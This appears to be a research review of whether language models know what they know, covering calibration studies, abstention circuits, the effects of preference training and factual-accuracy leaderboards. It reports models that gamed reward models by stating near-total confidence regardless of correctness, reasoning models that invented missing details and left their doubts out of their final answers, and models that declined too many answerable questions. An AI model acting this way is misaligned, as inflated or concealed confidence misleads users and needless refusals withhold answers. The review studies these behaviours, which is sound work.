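By the formula above, a model's advantage in predicting itself is 0.013. All of it comes from B's record, since the two models predicted A's record equally well. The researchers called the results mixed but encouraging, and found much the same on only the questions where the models differed. The other model still achieved about 96% of the improvement over chance that a model achieved when predicting itself. The remaining 4% is weak evidence that the models report their own knowledge, because the comparison used one pair of models and had no reported margin of error.

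### When the predictor can see the answer

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to judge their answers after giving them. They used Mistral 7B and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, each in a base and a chat version. The training set paired about 20,000 questions from a range of benchmarks with the model's own answers, marked right or wrong. Training fitted the model's self-evaluation score, the probability of "yes", to these marks. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11.

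On MMLU questions without the answer options, training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat simpler measures of confidence, and the gains from more data shrank after about 5,000. The trained models did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training set contained almost no social science questions, so they can't have relied only on having learned which subjects are hard.

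Kapoor and colleagues tested how much the models had learned from the questions alone. They replaced every answer in the training set with a wrong one but kept the original labels. The label "right" might now follow "Sydney", so the model could learn which questions tended to have right answers, but not what a right answer looks like. The resulting model did about as well as a small network that used the original model's internal state without changing it, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the performance but not all of it.

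The rest need not reflect a model's access to its own knowledge, because a predictor that sees the answer can also judge whether it is correct. A model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra can reject "Sydney" regardless of who wrote it. This may explain why, in the same study, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's correctness with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. Mistral is generally more capable and probably knew more of the answers. Classifiers trained on sentence embeddings from separate models also did about as well as the small network that read the answering model's internal state, so predicting correctness from that state does not by itself show that it contains information only that model has.

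Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the cross-model test with and without the answer to separate marking from prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 MMLU questions each and tested them on about 3,500. With the answer visible, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Qwen also had the higher MMLU score (83.5% against 78.3%), which is consistent with it marking the answers. With the answer hidden, the two predicted either model's correctness about equally well. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

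Those two accuracies can't show much of an advantage for either model. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have been about as accurate as either model. The researchers report similar trends for other model families and for models without this training, which strengthens their conclusion somewhat.

Their other main experiment gives better evidence that much of the useful information is shared between models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, telling it which model had written each answer, and compared it with eight copies that were each trained on one model's record. The combined version was better for all eight models, by 0.041 in AUROC on average. One of the eight was Qwen3-8B itself, so even a model predicting its own answers improved when it also learned from other models' mistakes. The combined version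 could still have used its own knowledge alongside the shared information.

### What changes inside the model

If fine-tuning only had to connect an existing internal signal to the right words, it should leave most of the model's processing unchanged. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR, and its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They then compared each layer's internal states before and after training, at the point where the model writes its confidence. Their similarity measure, which equals 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry, stayed close to 1 in every layer.

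They also converted each layer's intermediate states into the confidence digits those states made most likely. Before training, most of the probability ended up on high digits whether the answer was right or wrong, but after training, the late layers moved it to low digits for many wrong answers. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already present. By contrast, when they trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, the late layers changed progressively more. The model's parameters changed by a similar amount in both cases.

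These comparisons are correlational. They suggest that the signal existed before training, but it could equally reflect what the model knows or how hard the question is. The published averages show some evidence of both.

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confidence in right answers | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 53.4% | 29.3% |
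| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 38.9% | 20.7% |
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 54.5% | 32.9% |

The model was more confident in its wrong answers to Natural Questions than in its right answers to MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, so its confidence depended partly on the type of question. Within each set, it was still 16 to 36 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. That gap could reflect the model's own knowledge or differences in difficulty between questions in the same set.

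The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at single positions. Changing it at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while changing it at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. This is consistent with the model gathering the relevant information throughout its reasoning and only outputting it at the end. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because each intervention changed only one token's state.

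Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, intervened more extensively, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that had no special training in abstention. They used questions with no definite answer and questions whose source text lacked the necessary information. Just before a model responds, they measured

$$\Delta = (\text{highest score of a token that begins an answer}) - (\text{highest score of a token that begins an abstention})$$

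where the scores are the model's raw preferences before it converts them to probabilities. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. They tuned the gates to widen the gap between the two kinds of question, then applied pressure to open or close all of them. The components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose gates resisted this pressure. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

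Removing the components that favour answering lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. This shows that the components favouring answering help cause the decision. Amplifying the components that favour abstaining, by up to three times, cut wrongly attempted questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongly declined ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. The sum of the two rates hardly changed, so this intervention made the models abstain more often without making them better at choosing which questions to answer.

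A small network that took the contributions of these components as input did distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions better, and it reduced wrongly declined questions to 12.7%. But whether a passage contains the answer does not depend on who reads it. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the cases where the own-knowledge and difficulty accounts differ.

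### Training on knowing what one knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule out difficulty and other shortcuts. They asked a model a TriviaQA question in one conversation and asked it in a separate one to say "yes" or "no" to whether it knew the answer. The reward was 2 for a right answer with "yes", 0 for a wrong answer with "yes", and 1 for any answer with "no". On average, "yes" therefore earns more than "no" only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right.

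Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, the researchers used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary reinforcement learning. They made copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy on both tasks, and moved the model toward the copies that did best. They measured the result by

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

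The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it says "yes". $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a z-score, and $d'$ is the difference between the two z-scores, so a model that says "yes" equally often in both cases has a $d'$ of 0. For Qwen2.5-3B, training raised the hit rate from 23% to 71% and the false alarm rate from 15% to 31%, so $d'$ rose from 0.29 to 1.02.

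The last two columns below give the share of questions on which the model answered when it had the right answer or abstained when it didn't. They come from a prompt, not used in training, that let the model write "I don't know" instead of answering.

| Model | *d′* before | *d′* after | Match before | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 52.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 59.9% | 78.1% |
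| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 60.1% | 66.8% |

The researchers report that the improvement also carried over to other datasets and to languages other than English, although they trained the models only on English questions. These tests show that the models learned more than how to respond to one prompt. But the models could still be reporting the question's difficulty rather than their own knowledge, because a question about an obscure person is hard in any language or format.

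In another experiment, applying only the largest 10% of the parameter changes from training the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced about three quarters of the gain in $d'$. Much of the improvement therefore lies in a small part of the model, but the experiment doesn't show what information that part uses.

The most relevant test used facts that no other model could know. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half the questions and answers in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. They then gave it the yes-or-no training on TriviaQA alone. Its $d'$ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging its knowledge of them. If most of its right answers came from the half it had studied, a question's general difficulty would be a poor guide to whether the model knew the answer.

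However, this result is fragile because the score depends on a small number of "yes" replies. The model's yes-or-no replies matched its correctness on at most 54% of the fictional questions. Together with the reported accuracy and $d'$, this implies that it said "no" to more than nine in ten of them, although it got half right. The model may also have recognized questions it had seen before, which is information about its history but not quite about what it knows.

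### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The cross-model tests suggest that these predictors mostly learn to estimate a question's difficulty and, when the answer is visible, to judge whether it is correct. The only evidence that they learn to report the model's own knowledge is the small advantage in the 2022 experiment and the results on fictional facts. The internal studies show that the models already carry useful signals and that some components influence abstention, but these findings are consistent with both accounts.

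A stronger test would combine the fictional facts with a cross-model comparison. Researchers would make two copies of one model and teach each a different random half of a set of invented facts. Each copy would also see the questions from the other half without their answers, so that a question's familiarity would not reveal whether the copy had been taught the answer. Researchers would then train both copies to state their confidence on ordinary trivia, and ask each to state its confidence on the fictional questions before answering them.

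The copies start out equally capable, and the random split makes the two halves equally hard on average. If confidence reflects only difficulty, copy A's confidence should predict copy B's correctness as well as it predicts A's, and the advantage in the formula should be about zero. If confidence reflects what A itself knows, A should be confident about the facts that B lacks. If A's confidence perfectly separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones, the AUROC would be 1 for A's answers and 0 for B's.

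Researchers could then test the cause by removing a single fact from one copy of the model and asking the same question again. The question would be just as difficult for other models, so the copy's stated confidence should fall only if it depends on the copy's own knowledge.

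## How far current models admit doubt

Most of the training experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The models that most people use come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train them for many purposes besides calibration. Training on human preferences, a common stage, can make a model sound more certain.

### What preference training does to confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Neither method checks whether an answer is right, except when the people comparing responses notice a mistake.

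*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the early evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by concentrating probability on fewer answers. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

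*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B by the probabilities they give to different meanings. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. According to the paper, this is because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and DPO does not.

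The damage can often be repaired. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using a small pretrained model as a reference cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07. The damage is also not universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC after post-training than before, at every size and with all three measures of confidence. The effect therefore seems to depend on how a developer trains its models.

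### Reward models that prefer high numbers

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models cause overconfidence. They took two copies of the same response and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the response. A model trained on these rewards can therefore increase its reward by stating higher confidence, whether or not its answer is right.

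They tried two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence after responses that people chose and low confidence after those they rejected. The second removes the confidence from the response, obtains its reward $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$. With the confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

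$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the average is 1, a response worth 2 earns 2.8 at 90% confidence and 1.2 at 10%, while a response worth 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. This reverses the incentive for poor responses, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the best report is always 100% or 0%, depending on whether the model expects its response to be better than average.

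The table averages their results for Llama3-8B over six datasets, with the model answering directly instead of reasoning first.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 53.8% |
| The same, with retrained reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% |
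| The same, with adjusted reward | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% |

Ordinary RLHF didn't raise the average ECE here, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harming calibration. The third row is a better test of their explanation, because the original reward model scored stated confidence during that training. ECE rose and discrimination almost disappeared. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the trained model got 10.5% right, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.50, so it must have stated full confidence after almost every answer.

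Compared with ordinary RLHF, both remedies lowered ECE with little or no loss of accuracy, but the best ECE was still 0.33. AUROC stayed near 0.55, so the models mainly learned to state lower confidence, without getting much better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

### Small open models as released

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested the stated confidence of seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines, having set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. Each model answered 524 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage, using greedy decoding and a short prompt. On average, 91.7% of the confidence ratings were 95% or higher, although the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

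Cacioli judged all seven models' confidence invalid as a guide to individual answers, but the rule behind that judgment is debatable. It splits confidence at 50% and fails any model that puts more than 95% of its answers on one side, so a model whose confidence varied usefully between 55% and 99% would also fail. The share of answers given at least 95% confidence is more informative, and it was so high that users have little basis for telling which answers to trust. Confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68, mostly because of the few answers given lower confidence.

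Asking models to state their confidence with one of ten phrases instead of a number gave worse results. Five models that had answered most questions correctly now got fewer than 5% right, apparently because the instruction to classify confidence interfered with answering the question. Cacioli considers this a fault of that particular prompt.

The study can't show whether preference training caused the high numbers, because its only base model didn't state a confidence. It also covers only trivia, one wording of the numerical prompt and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Averaged across the seven models, confidence fell on harder questions (a rank correlation of 0.50), so the numbers contained some information about difficulty.

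A follow-up, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, describes an attempt to fix this problem by training Google's Gemma 3 4B to state its success rate over ten samples. The version planned in advance failed, but after a filter was removed from the training data, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on new questions. Because that change came after the first result, it needs an independent test.

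### Questions that have no definite answer

A model can also express doubt by pointing out that a question can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions and groups the questions into six kinds, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many people will live in Canberra in 2300? |
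| False premise | When did Sydney become the capital of Australia? |
| Out-of-date information | Who won yesterday's election? |
| Subjective | Is Canberra nicer than Sydney? |
| Missing context | Ann buys four apples. How much does she pay? |
| Unclear intent | How far away is the capital? |

The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Abstaining includes expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification or noting the false premise. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

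The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a range of open models, all of which are now old. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores.

Training for reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants from which they were made. They also did worse on mathematics and science questions from which necessary information had been deleted, even though reasoning training had improved their accuracy on answerable questions of the same type. They often invented the missing details.

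Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but didn't improve abstention, and even reduced abstention on one mathematics set. The written reasoning often contained doubts missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't act on the difference. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, so the pattern may not hold for every developer's method.

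Tülu 3 helps to show which stages of training affect abstention, because the Allen Institute published the model after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, reduced it, which is consistent with the incentive to guess in such training. The results also show that preference training such as DPO can make a model more willing to challenge a question, whatever its effect on stated confidence.

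A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with few additional mistaken abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider such a prompt useful in practice but doubt that it teaches a model to reason about uncertainty.

### Factual questions that penalize mistakes

More recent figures for widely used models come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its questions have short, definite answers, so a model that abstains either doesn't know the answer or doubts the one it has. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching and are told in the prompt to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

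A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention or partly right answer scores zero, so the break-even point is a 50% chance of being right. The net score is the total points divided by the number of questions, multiplied by 100.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* get right:

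$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

At launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, of all questions. With accuracy $A$ and $H$ both written as fractions, the net score is

$$100\,[A - H(1 - A)]$$

A missing figure can therefore be calculated from the other two, and the table does this where necessary. Its rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The table draws on the launch paper, the leaderboards that Artificial Analysis published in March and April 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as it stood on 1 November.

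| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

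The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others because they use a newer set of 3,000 questions, from which Artificial Analysis had removed those that had become too easy.

Whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, with 68% of questions right to Gemini 4 Carbon's 58.6%, but it also got 22% wrong, compared with 4.6%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the two tie when 68 − 22*L* = 58.6 − 4.6*L*, so $L$ is about 0.54. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a mistake does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if it does more.

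OpenAI's newer models have also become more cautious. On the old questions in September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, so it got at most about 21% of questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 in April.

How often a model abstains can change quickly while its knowledge stays about the same. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical accuracy, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. The newer model evidently declined to answer many questions that its predecessor had guessed wrong, while losing very few right answers.

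A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining too many questions. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The lowest among the November models was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) has a headline calling Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon's rate was 11%. Argon's net score wasn't among the top three, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of the declined questions a model would have got right, so it can't measure whether a model declines too often.

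The test measures whether a model uses one confidence cut-off well after an explicit warning about mistakes, and it does not ask for a percentage. The results therefore provide little evidence about the model's calibration at other confidence levels or its behavior in ordinary conversation without that warning.

Developers now have some reason to care about the result, because it counts toward Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% of the index's weight and a low hallucination rate another 5%. At Gemini 4 Carbon's scores, answering one more question would raise the index on average only if the chance of being right were above about 58%. The index therefore differs from the accuracy-only grading that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

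### What the results reveal about training

The Allen Institute discloses the most about training among the developers discussed here. It released Tülu 3's training data and intermediate versions, so Kirichenko and colleagues could suggest that the model has trouble with questions with missing context because the data contained few of them.

The evidence for the commercial models consists of results, which don't show what caused them. A fall in wrong answers on a leaderboard could have come from rewarding abstention, from better preference data or from a change in how the model reasons. Research from the same companies doesn't identify the cause either. Kadavath and colleagues trained models at Anthropic to predict their own success, and Chaudhry and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 1.0 to use uncertainty phrases, but both experiments are years older than the current products.

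The figures also go out of date within weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three models released between 9 and 18 November, after the leaderboard results in the table: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.
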